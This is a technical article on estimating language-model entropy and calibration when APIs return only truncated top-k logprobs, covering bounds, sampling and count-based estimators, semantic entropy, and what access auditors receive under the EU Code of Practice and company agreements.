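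A single path gives no useful upper bound on the whole answer's entropy. If the model opens its greeting with "Hello", the auditor learns nothing about what would have followed the other openings, which have a combined probability of 0.393. If the greeting had one more token, those unseen continuations could add between 0 and 6.1 bits, and every further token could add as much again. Repeated draws can estimate the whole answer's entropy, as a later section explains, but they can't give a guaranteed upper bound.

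Moslonka and colleagues use a path measure of this kind to detect false answers. They average the truncated sums over the tokens in one generated text and call the result the entropy production rate. On TriviaQA, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 across four open models. A measure can therefore help rank answers even if it doesn't estimate entropy accurately.

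The sampling temperature also affects the average. In the "Yes" or "No" example, the average over many paths equals the true entropy only if the model samples from the distribution that the API returns. If the API returns probabilities at a temperature of 1 but the model samples at a lower one, likely paths come up too often, and the auditor gets the wrong average even with complete lists at every position.

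## How much does the missing tail matter for an audit?

For multiple-choice questions, the missing tail hardly matters, because the few tokens that count are almost always on the list. It matters much more when an auditor wants the entropy of open-ended text, flattens the probabilities to correct overconfidence, or tests whether a model chooses at random among more options than the list can hold. Instruction tuning usually shrinks the tail, which makes entropy easier to measure but a worse guide to whether the answer is right.

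### Multiple-choice and yes-or-no answers

On a multiple-choice test, researchers usually keep only the probabilities of the answer letters and rescale them to add up to 1. Suppose the letters have a total probability of $S$, and one of them, with probability $m$, is missing from the list. If the chosen letter has probability $p$, its confidence should be $p/S$, but the list gives $p/(S-m)$. The error is

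$$\frac{p}{S-m} - \frac{p}{S} = \frac{p}{S-m} \times \frac{m}{S} \;\le\; \frac{m}{S}$$

so it can't exceed the missing letter's share of the letters' total. If all the letters are on the list, the error is zero, however much probability the rest of the vocabulary has.

Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, ran four models himself with software that can return about 99,000 logprobs per position. He cut the lists to various lengths and recalculated expected calibration error (ECE) each time. ECE was the same at every length from five tokens upward. This is a blog post without peer review, and its text doesn't name the four models. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists what appears to be the paper he announced, *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, which reports a maximum change in ECE of 0.00006.

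Sneiderman used two one-sided tests (TOST) because an ordinary significance test with too few questions often misses a real difference. In TOST, the researcher chooses a margin in advance, here an ECE difference of 0.02, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out both a rise and a fall larger than that. All four models passed with p < 0.001.

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* applies the same method to three other comparisons, one of them between temperatures, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With 198 questions and a margin of 0.015 in the Brier score, all three were inconclusive.

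Tests with more options need longer lists to include every answer letter. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that a list of 200 tokens contained every letter for only 78.6% of questions on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options. But a token outside the top 200 can't have a probability above 1/201, or about 0.5%, and the missing letters had a negligible effect on confidence.

Truncation matters just as little for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) used the probability of "yes" to rank three models' verdicts on mathematics problems. Cutting the distribution to 20 tokens changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001. Near-certainty was a bigger limitation. For Gemma 3 on GSM8K, 96% of the probabilities were at most 0.02 or at least 0.98, and the 1,319 verdicts had only 144 distinct values, leaving ties that a longer token list can't break.

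Other choices affect calibration figures far more than list length does. Sneiderman compared five ways of combining token probabilities into one confidence for a longer answer, including the product, the geometric mean and the first token alone. The choice of method changed ECE by 0.15 to 0.29, depending on the model. Across 11 models, ECE varied even more, from 0.066 for Qwen3-235B to 0.564 for Gemma-3n-E4B. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B had an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 39%.

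### Open-ended text

In open-ended text, many tokens could be reasonable continuations, so more of the probability falls outside the list. Sneiderman measured this in 140 completions. Lists of 20 omitted more than 1% of the probability at about one token position in five, and the omitted probability was about 100 times larger than on multiple-choice questions at every list length.

The mean tail mass shows how much this matters for entropy. By the bounds in the previous section, the average gap between the highest and lowest possible entropy is at most the mean tail mass times $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of hidden tokens. The documentation of *logprobe*, Sneiderman's program, includes three sample responses that we can use:

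| Sample | List length | Mean tail mass | Largest possible average gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, factual answer | 5 | 0.10% | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini, creative writing | 20 | 1.15% | 0.20 |
| GPT-2, scoring a short text | 5 | 30.0% | 4.7 |

The last column assumes a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens for GPT-4o-mini and 50,257 for GPT-2. In the creative sample, the listed tokens contribute 1.35 bits per position, so an uncertainty of up to 0.20 bits is noticeable but tolerable. Each row is a single response, and the GPT-2 text has only nine tokens, so these are examples rather than typical values.

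In *HALT*, a larger study, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) found a similar range. The 20 most likely tokens held 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 language models. They conclude that entropy computed from 20 tokens closely approximates the full value, but they infer this from the probability mass without comparing the entropies. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, if the tokens outside the top 20 hold 0.3% of the probability on average, the mean difference in entropy is at most 0.05 bits. If they hold 5%, it could be 0.85 bits. The conclusion is therefore safe for models at the top of the range but may not hold for those at the bottom.

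### Detecting wrong answers

Many audits need only a score that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so they don't require exact entropies. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens written by Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, and found that the median tail mass was below 0.0001 when each list contained the top ten tokens. They present this as support for estimating entropy from short lists.

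But the median can be tiny even when a few positions account for most of the missing entropy. In the previous section's 100-token answer, the median tail mass was 0.0001, yet one position like the greeting caused nearly all the uncertainty. This pattern is plausible because many tokens only finish a word or follow from grammar, while a few decide what the sentence is about. The mean tail mass, about 0.002 in that example, would reveal the problem.

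The detection results are still good. The table shows AUROCs with lists of 15 tokens. "Plain" is the average of the listed entropy contributions over the answer. "Weighted" gives each rank on the list a weight learned from labeled TriviaQA answers, and also uses the highest contribution that each rank reaches anywhere in the answer.

| Model | TriviaQA: plain | TriviaQA: weighted | WebQuestions: plain | WebQuestions: weighted | Financial report: plain | Financial report: weighted |
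|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.625 | 0.648 | 0.810 | 0.828 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.682 | 0.732 | 0.828 | 0.893 |
| Phi-4 | 0.782 | 0.854 | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.910 | 0.936 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.654 | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.818 |

WebQuestions is a second set of factual questions. The financial test measures whether the score can identify answers written without the relevant pages of a company report. It uses only 50 questions about one document. Another language model marked the factual answers as right or wrong, and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333.

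Moslonka and colleagues report that for several models, detection stopped improving at around 8 to 10 listed tokens, and they plot this for Falcon 3 on TriviaQA. Shapiro and colleagues found a similar slowdown with a different detector, a small neural network that reads the list at each position in order. Its macro-F1, which averages a measure of precision and recall over right and wrong answers, rose from 0.593 with one token to 0.658 with ten, but only to 0.670 with 20.

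Which text is scored can matter more than the length of the list. When Shapiro and colleagues used only the average top-20 entropy, macro-F1 was 0.329, about the same as giving every response the same label (0.327). The plain score in the table did much better, probably because Moslonka and colleagues measured each model's entropy on its own answers. Shapiro and colleagues ran one model over responses collected from many sources, where high entropy may only mean that the model would have worded the response differently. They also used a single threshold for very different tasks.

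A high AUROC for detecting errors doesn't show that entropy is measured well, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An auditor can use such scores to look for likely errors, but not to report a model's entropy or compare it with another model's.

Some audits don't need the tail. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* proposes detecting unannounced changes to a provider's model by comparing the average logprobs of a single output token over time.

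### Correcting overconfidence from a short list

Overconfident probabilities need flattening, and this is where a short list causes the most trouble. Changing the temperature from 1 to $T$ gives token $i$ the probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{\text{listed}} p_j^{1/T} + \sum_{\text{hidden}} p_j^{1/T}}$$

The denominator cancels when we compare two listed tokens, so their new ratio is exactly $(p_i/p_j)^{1/T}$. Their actual probabilities depend on the second sum, which the list doesn't determine. For the five-token greeting list in the previous section, the probability of "Hello" could be:

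| Temperature | Lowest possible | Highest possible | If we rescale only the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.761 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the hidden tokens have almost no effect and the top-k list is enough. At a temperature of 2, each token is weighted by the square root of its probability, so thousands of very unlikely hidden tokens can together hold nearly all the probability. Rescaling only the listed tokens then gives a value more than twice the highest the true value could be. Requesting a temperature of 2 from the API doesn't help if the API reports logprobs computed before temperature is applied.

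Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, because only the letters' ratios matter. To fit a temperature, an auditor takes questions with known answers and finds the value of $T$ with the lowest log loss:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \; -\sum_{q} \ln \frac{p_{q,\text{correct}}^{1/T}}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p_{q,j}^{1/T}}$$

Every letter should be on the list, because flattening the distribution also magnifies the effect of leaving one out. If the letters have probabilities of 0.94, 0.05, 0.0099 and 0.0001, leaving out the last one changes the top letter's confidence by 0.0001 at temperature 1 and by 0.006 at temperature 2.

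Recalculating the probability of a multi-token answer at a different temperature requires the full distribution at every position, which a top-20 list doesn't provide. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, notes that dividing the answer's total logprob by $T$ gives the wrong result, because each token's probability has to be rescaled separately. Ansari stored the full logits of open models and could then calculate results for 29 combinations of temperature and sampling cutoffs without running the models again.

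An auditor can instead recalibrate one confidence score per answer and ignore the vocabulary. Platt scaling does this by fitting a curve $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$ that converts a score $s$ into a probability that the answer is right. In TriviaQA tests reported in *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025), Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.315 to 0.144 without examples in the prompt and from 0.136 to 0.013 with them. The AUROCs stayed at 0.729 and 0.563. Without examples, the Brier score improved to 0.250, the same as a constant confidence of 0.5 would get, so the confidence still wasn't very informative despite the much lower ECE.

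A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and not on others. *Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* describes a method that uses each token's features to predict a separate temperature $\tau$ for it, giving $p_i = \text{softmax}(z/\tau)_i$. The predictor is fitted to an ordinary SFT dataset and reportedly improves calibration by roughly 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three tests.

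| Method | Access to the model | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature for multiple-choice letters | A list that includes every letter | Questions with known answers |
| One temperature for open-ended text | Full logits at every position | Text or answers to fit it to |
| Platt scaling | One confidence score per answer | Answers marked right or wrong |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | Full logits and token-level features | An SFT dataset |

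In practice, only the first and third methods are open to an auditor with an ordinary API.

### Random choices

An auditor may also want to know whether a model can choose at random, for example to break a tie or simulate a survey. There is no right answer in these tasks, and a good model should have high entropy. Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten such prompts, with five responses to each. A second version of each prompt asked for a fair or random choice. These are some of the entropies for GPT-4.1 in bits, with the tail treated as one extra token:

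| Prompt | Outcomes | Uniform choice | Plain prompt | Fair or random choice requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 2 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 3 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 0.66 |
| Roll a die | 6 | 2.58 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Spin a roulette wheel | 38 | 5.25 | 3.39 | 3.34 |
| Pick a playing card | 52 | 5.70 | 2.44 | 3.49 |
| Pick a month and day | 365 | 8.51 | 2.85 | 3.8 |

Every outcome of the coin, the die and rock-paper-scissors fits on a list of 20, so the low entropies are convincing. Both models answered "heads" for the coin and "4" for the die every time. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4.1's choice varied less when the prompt asked for a random throw.

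For the other seven prompts, the comparison with a uniform choice is unfair, as the previous section showed for the books of the Bible. With 20 listed tokens and one category for everything else, the entropy at one position can't exceed $\log_2 21$, or 4.39 bits, and a uniform choice has more than that on all seven prompts. On the roulette prompt, a uniform model would score 3.27 bits if each pocket began with its own token. GPT-4.1 scored higher than that, although its answers had an average probability of 0.13, five times what a fair wheel would give.

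An auditor with access to the weights doesn't need a top-k list, because they can calculate the probability of any answer. Ansari asked open models for a random integer between 1 and $N$ and calculated the probability of every possible answer, adding up its spellings and including the probability that the model stops after the number. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's distribution was less uniform. For Gemma 3 4B with $N = 30$, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform rose from 0.135 in the base model to 0.966 in the tuned one. When its reply began with "Answer: ", the tuned model assigned 17 a probability of 1.000.

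Running the same models on two machines with different hardware and number formats changed the distributions by a median of 0.017 on this scale, so an auditor shouldn't conclude much from a difference of that size between two providers, even if it is calculated exactly.

*Sampling More, Getting Less*, by Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso when asked for a random city, and that raising the temperature produces invalid or nonsensical text before it restores enough variety. The greeting example shows why this can happen. A temperature of 2 raises the hidden tokens' share of the probability from 20% to somewhere between 60% and 98%, and the list doesn't show whether those tokens are other greetings or nonsense.

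### What tuning does to the tail

Tuning concentrates probability, so it should leave less outside the top-k list. Nobody seems to have published a study that directly compares tail mass in base models and their tuned versions, but several related measurements suggest that tuning shrinks the tail.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) found that tuned versions of models put significantly more probability than base versions on the relevant tokens, such as "red" and "blue" in a question about drawing marbles. Two models were exceptions on one type of question. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that tuning usually reduced the effective number of choices per token by a factor of two to five. At the start of a response, the number could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits of entropy to 0.3.

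The closest thing to a paired tail measurement comes from Cheng and colleagues, who repeated their comparison of base and tuned models with the 5,000 likeliest tokens instead of 100. The table shows how many bits per token this added, calculated from their published results:

| Task | Qwen3 8B: base | Qwen3 8B: tuned | Llama 3.1 8B: base | Llama 3.1 8B: tuned | Gemma 3 12B: base | Gemma 3 12B: tuned |
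|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Coding | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Sentence completion | 1.63 | 0.01 | 1.56 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Stories | 0.57 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

In 10 of the 12 pairs, the longer list increased the tuned model's measured entropy much less than the base model's, often by almost nothing. These figures don't isolate the effect of list length, because the models also wrote new text and could now choose from all 5,000 tokens. A rare token can derail a response and raise the entropy of everything after it. This may explain tuned Llama's result on mathematics, where the increase nearly disappears if every response counts equally instead of every token. A few long, derailed responses probably caused most of that increase. On stories, the increase remains large under either weighting,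 so an auditor shouldn't assume that every tuned model has a small tail.

A comparison that uses short lists can therefore understate how much entropy tuning removes. For Qwen3 8B on sentence completion, the drop was 1.5 bits per token when measured from the top 100 tokens and 3.1 bits from the top 5,000. The earlier estimate that tuning raised the total entropy of Gemma's stories by 29% also came from the top 100 tokens. With the top 5,000, the estimated rise was 4%, with a standard error of 7 percentage points, so there may be no rise at all.

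A smaller tail lets us measure entropy more precisely, but it doesn't make entropy a better guide to how often the model is right. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.60 and another answer 0.30, leaving a tail of 0.10, and the top answer is right 60% of the time. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the entropy could be anywhere from 1.30 to 3.06 bits. After tuning, the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.0199, the tail is 0.0001, and the top answer is right 65% of the time. The entropy is now between 0.142 and 0.144 bits, but a calibrated model with 65% confidence in its top answer would have at least 0.93 bits.

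The range of possible entropies accounts only for what the hidden tokens might add. To check whether the listed probabilities are themselves too high, an auditor needs questions with known answers.

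## What can an auditor do when the list is too short or missing?

If an API returns the logprob of every token the model draws, an auditor can estimate entropy by averaging surprisals over repeated draws, however short the top-k list is. Without logprobs, the auditor can only count how often each answer comes up, and the entropy calculated from 100 draws can't exceed 6.64 bits. Access to the model's logits would remove the limits imposed by short lists and missing logprobs. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists logits among the things evaluators may need, but press accounts of the companies' own 2026 agreements with evaluators don't mention them.

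### Averaging the surprisal of repeated draws

Suppose an auditor sends the same prompt $N$ times and records the logprob of the token drawn each time. If $Y$ is one draw and $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$ are all of them, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 p(Y)\bigr] = \sum_i p_i\,(-\log_2 p_i) = H$$

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(Y_n)\Bigr] = \frac{1}{N} \times N H = H$$

The average surprisal is therefore an unbiased estimate of entropy, even with a single draw. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the general result that averaging any quantity over $N$ independent samples from a model yields an unbiased estimate, with variance proportional to $1/N$. If surprisal has a standard deviation of 3 bits, 900 draws give a standard error of 3/√900 = 0.1 bit. Halving that error takes four times as many draws. At 900 draws each,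 measuring 100 positions would take 90,000 requests.

An auditor who also has a top-k list can do better. The listed tokens' contribution to entropy is known exactly, and so is the tail mass $M$. Only the average surprisal of the hidden tokens is missing, so the auditor can estimate it from the draws that fall outside the list:

$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} -p_i \log_2 p_i \;+\; M \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log_2 p(Y_j)$$

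Here $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ are the sampled tokens that aren't on the list. To keep the estimate unbiased, the auditor can fix $m$ in advance and sample until $m$ such tokens have appeared.

For the five-token greeting list in the earlier sections, the entropy could be anywhere from 2.55 to 4.77 bits. Suppose 100 other greetings share half of the hidden probability evenly, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the other half. The true entropy is then 4.07 bits. The table shows how many draws it takes to reach a standard error of 0.1 bit:

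| Method | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| Average the surprisal of every draw | 3,300 |
| Add the exact listed part to an average that counts listed draws as zero | 3,800 |
| Add the exact listed part to $M$ times the average surprisal of hidden draws | 410 |

The method in the middle row is easy to use by mistake. It is also unbiased, but it ignores the known tail mass, so its result depends on how many draws happen to fall in the tail. The last method needs only about 83 hidden tokens, which takes around 410 draws because one draw in five is hidden. When the tail mass is below 0.01, sampling adds little because the list alone determines the entropy to within about 0.2 bits.

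### Conditions for an unbiased estimate

The draws have to come from the distribution that the logprobs describe, which Moslonka and colleagues note is typically the one at a temperature of 1. In the four-city example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 but using logprobs from a temperature of 1 would give an average surprisal of 1.36 bits. That matches neither the entropy at a temperature of 1 (1.75 bits) nor the entropy at 0.5 (1.19 bits).

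An auditor who knows the temperature $T$ can correct the average by weighting each draw by $p^{\,1-1/T}$ and dividing by the total weight. This leaves a small bias that shrinks with more draws. At a temperature of 0.5 the weight is $1/p$, so a few rare tokens can dominate the result.

Any sampling cutoff also has to be off. If the software could draw only the five listed greetings, the average surprisal would settle at 1.42 bits, well below the lowest possible entropy, and more draws wouldn't help.

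The API must also return real logprobs for unlisted tokens. OpenAI's −9999 placeholder breaks the method because it replaces the surprisals of unlisted tokens, which the method is most useful for measuring. Users on OpenAI's community forum have also reported errors in the data, including top-k lists that don't match the token in the response and GPT-4o logprobs that change between runs, so an auditor should repeat a few requests and compare the listed values before paying for hundreds of draws.

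### Estimating the entropy of whole answers

To estimate the entropy of a whole answer, the auditor can add up the surprisals of its tokens and average the totals over many answers. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. Suppose that at each of 100 positions a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whatever came before. The answer's entropy is 46.9 bits, and the total surprisal has a standard deviation of 9.5 bits, so the auditor needs about 90 answers to get a standard error of 1 bit.

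Adding up the entropies of the next-token distributions along each answer, instead of the surprisals, gives 46.9 bits every time, so one answer is enough. This method, which statisticians call Rao-Blackwellization, works because of the chain rule. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses it to estimate the entropy of upcoming text and reports very low variance with two to four sampled continuations. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that a similar estimator for KL divergence, which calculates each step exactly, is unbiased and never has higher variance than plain sampling.

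The gain is smaller when most of the variation comes from which path the answer takes. In the earlier example where the model answers "Yes" or "No" and explains its answer only if it is "No", both methods give either 1 or 5 bits.

The exact calculation needs the full distribution at every position. With only a top-k list, the auditor can add up the lower and upper bounds along each answer, then average each total over many answers. The two averages estimate a range that contains the whole answer's entropy. A single answer isn't enough to estimate this range.

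### Estimating entropy from counts

When an API returns text without logprobs, the simplest approach is to treat observed frequencies as probabilities. This is the plug-in estimate:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{plug-in}} = -\sum_{u} \frac{N_u}{N} \log_2 \frac{N_u}{N}$$

where $N_u$ is the number of times answer $u$ came up in $N$ draws.

The plug-in estimate is too low on average. With two draws from the four-city distribution, it is 0 bits if the cities match, which happens 34% of the time, and 1 bit if they differ. Its average is 0.66 bits, while the true entropy is 1.75 bits. More draws reduce the bias, but the estimate still assigns zero probability to answers that haven't come up.

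The estimate also cannot exceed $\log_2 N$ for $N$ draws, which it reaches when every draw is different. This limit is 3.32 bits for 10 draws and 6.64 bits for 100. A model that picks among 1,000 words and one that picks among 100,000 could both produce 100 different words in 100 draws, and the estimate would be the same.

The Miller-Madow correction adds an approximation of the missing amount:

$$\hat{H}_{\text{MM}} = \hat{H}_{\text{plug-in}} + \frac{K-1}{2N \ln 2}$$

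where $K$ is the number of different answers seen. It works well when the sample contains nearly all the possible answers. If many are missing, $K$ is too small and so is the correction.

The Chao-Shen estimate uses answers that came up only once as evidence of others still unseen. If $f_1$ answers came up once, the Good-Turing formula estimates the total probability of unseen answers as $f_1/N$. Chao and Shen shrink the observed frequencies to make room for it, so that $\tilde{p}_u = (1 - f_1/N)\,N_u/N$, and then calculate

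$$\hat{H}_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_{u} \frac{\tilde{p}_u \log_2 \tilde{p}_u}{1 - (1-\tilde{p}_u)^N}$$

The denominator is the chance that an answer with probability $\tilde{p}_u$ appears at least once in $N$ draws. Dividing by it gives rare answers more weight, which compensates for similarly rare answers that the sample missed.

Suppose a model picks one of 365 dates uniformly at random, so the entropy is 8.51 bits. The table shows two samples of 100 draws that could easily come from such a model:

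| Sample | Plug-in | Miller-Madow | Chao-Shen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 dates once, 10 twice, one three times | 6.40 | 7.02 | 8.61 |
| 85 dates once, 6 twice, one three times | 6.48 | 7.13 | 9.26 |

Chao-Shen comes much closer to the true value, but it varies more between samples. It also fails when every draw is different, because the estimated coverage is then zero and the formula becomes 0/0. An auditor who sees no repeats should report that the entropy is too high to measure with that many draws.

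*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes a method for very small samples. The method starts with a guess at the total probability of unseen answers, shrinks the observed frequencies to match, and spreads the guessed probability over an estimated number of unseen answers. It then calculates how much probability a sample of that size should miss on average, and adjusts the guess until it equals that amount. McCabe and Huang tested the method with 10 draws from each of 72 artificial distributions. It had the lowest average error whenever there were more possible answers than draws.

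Those distributions had at most 50 categories, far fewer than a language model's vocabulary, so the result applies better to distinct answers than to tokens. McCabe and Huang note that no entropy estimator based only on counts is unbiased in general, so an auditor can choose a better correction but can't eliminate the bias entirely.

Counts of sampled tokens can also help when the API lists the most likely tokens but masks the rest. The entropy is then the one-bucket estimate plus $M$ times the entropy within the tail, and the auditor can estimate the tail entropy from the counts. For the greeting, 900 draws would include about 183 tokens from the tail. Even if all of these were different, the plug-in method would give a total of only 3.13 bits, although the true entropy could be as high as 4.77 bits.

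An auditor can measure calibration from counts more easily than entropy. If a model gives the same answer in 70 of 100 draws, its confidence in that answer is 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.05, no matter how many rare answers it also gives. With enough questions whose answers are known, the auditor can compare confidence with accuracy, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with 50 draws per question.

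### What fixed temperatures and hidden reasoning take away

Some providers don't let users change the temperature of certain models, such as GPT-6 Astra. If the fixed value is 1 and there is no cutoff, an auditor loses little. If the provider doesn't disclose the setting, counts still describe the answers customers get, but the auditor can't tell whether low entropy comes from the model or from the sampling. Comparisons between two providers' models are unreliable for the same reason.

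When a model uses hidden reasoning, each draw includes a new chain of reasoning, so the counts estimate the distribution of answers across chains rather than the next-token distribution after one chain. In the earlier example, where 70% of chains conclude "A" and 30% conclude "B", the answers have an entropy of 0.88 bits, while the answer token after any single chain has almost none.

The 0.88-bit figure is the more useful one for calibration. But the auditor can't hold the reasoning fixed to see how much uncertainty remains after it, or find the step where the chains diverged. Each draw also requires generating a full chain, so if reasoning takes 2,000 tokens, 100 draws use 200,000 tokens for one question.

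Companies sometimes share hidden reasoning with evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Counting exact answers doesn't work well for full sentences, because almost every reply is worded differently. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by counting meanings instead. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions that Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed.

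With logprobs, the probability of a meaning $s$ is the total probability of the sampled replies that express it, divided by the total for all sampled replies:

$$p(s) \approx \frac{\sum_{d \in s} p(d)}{\sum_{d} p(d)}$$

The count-only version uses the share of replies with that meaning, as in the first section's example of Paris and Lyon. It needs no logprobs, so it works with any chat service.

Both versions measure disagreement about the answer, not token entropy. But a model's true semantic entropy is never higher than the entropy of its full replies, because grouping replies by meaning can't raise entropy.

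The count-only version is a plug-in estimate, so it is biased downward. McCabe and colleagues measured the bias in five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared estimates from ten replies with a reference value, the logprob version calculated from 100 replies. The table shows the mean squared error, averaged over the five models from the published results:

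| Questions | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO (up to 722 acceptable answers) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

Their hybrid method replaces the coverage in the Chao-Shen formula with the number of meanings seen divided by an estimate of the total. That estimate is usually the larger of two figures, one based on meanings that came up only once and the other on how strongly the replies imply one another. When every reply has a different meaning, Chao-Shen fails, but the hybrid still works because it can use the second figure alone.

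The reference values may also be wrong. If the sum in the logprob version includes repeated replies, it weights common wordings twice, once by how often they appear and once by their probability. Suppose half of a model's replies are "Paris" in a single wording, and the other half are "Lyon" in ten equally likely wordings. The semantic entropy should be 1 bit, but the formula with repeats tends toward 0.44 bits. The hybrid's smaller error is encouraging, but a better test would use distributions whose entropy is known.

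A good entropy estimate may not matter much for finding wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues found that two estimates of the number of meanings did better than all but one of the other methods that need no logprobs. In the later study, a variant of SENECA ranked third among several methods for detecting incorrect responses, and only one other entropy-based method beat it. Neither result covers a large commercial reasoning model, whose replies may agree with each other much more often.

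### Which kind of access would help most?

A provider could compute the entropy at each position and return it with the token. The auditor would then have the entropy directly, and the risk of someone extracting the model's weights would be low. A model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 200,000 has about 819 million weights in its final layer, so reconstructing them from one rounded number per position would be very slow. The entropy would also give a competitor much less to train on than a list of 20 tokens does.

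The auditor would have to trust the provider's calculation, but could partly check it. For the greeting, any reported entropy outside 2.55 to 4.77 bits would be wrong. Where the API returns true logprobs for sampled tokens, their average surprisal provides a tighter check.

Reporting the tail mass separately would help much less, because an auditor can already calculate it from an ordinary top-k list. A separate figure is useful mainly when the API rescales the list.

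A longer list narrows the range of possible entropies. Distillation is a larger concern than exposure of the weights, because the extraction attacks depend on patterns among the logits that appear only when the list is long enough. In the earlier toy model with two internal numbers, a list must contain more than two logits to show a pattern. In a model with 4,096 internal numbers, a list of a few hundred tokens is too short to show one, provided that users can't use a logit bias to reveal other tokens at the same position.

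With full logits, the auditor could calculate entropy exactly at any temperature and recalibrate open-ended text. But the extraction attacks also need full logits. A supervised setting lowers this risk if the auditor's code runs on the provider's computers and only the results leave. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) considers cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both the provider's model and the auditor's tests.

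Access to the base model lets an auditor estimate how much of the overconfidence came from later training. It doesn't replace the other options, because the auditor needs the same probability data from both models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) mentions an API for a "helpful-only" or base model as a form of access for outside testers. The two aren't interchangeable here, because a helpful-only model isn't trained to refuse harmful requests but has still learned to follow instructions, so it may already have lost calibration.

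| Access | What it adds | What it leaves open | Extraction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy from the provider | Exact entropy at each position | Recalibration at other temperatures | Low |
| Tail mass from the provider | Little, if there is already a list | How the tail is divided | Low |
| A few hundred listed tokens | A narrower range for entropy | The remaining tail | Low for weights, higher for distillation |
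| Full logits under supervision | Entropy and recalibration at any temperature | Whether outsiders can repeat the result | High if logits leave the building, otherwise lower |
| Base model | The effect of later training | Anything the returned data omit | Depends on the data, plus a risk of misuse |

For routine audits, provider-computed entropy best balances usefulness and risk. Full logits are worth the extra precautions when an auditor needs to recalibrate a model or check the provider's own figures.

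### What rules and company agreements say about logits

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which Future of Life Institute publishes online, applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to give evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, activations, gradients, chains of thought and "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)". The same terms cover independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for companies that can't find qualified evaluators.

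This isn't a general right to logits. The words "as appropriate" let a company argue that a particular test doesn't need them. Also, the required evaluations are about systemic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The code lists hallucination and unreliable performance as possible sources of such risks, so a calibration test could qualify but isn't guaranteed to.

Under the code, companies should also protect unreleased models from theft, for example by limiting the rate of output. Such limits would slow down an auditor who needs hundreds of draws at every position.

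The companies' agreements with embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems, are less specific. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published in October 2026, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The article doesn't mention logits. Excluding architecture could conflict with sharing full sets of logits, because enough of them would reveal the size of the model's internal representation.

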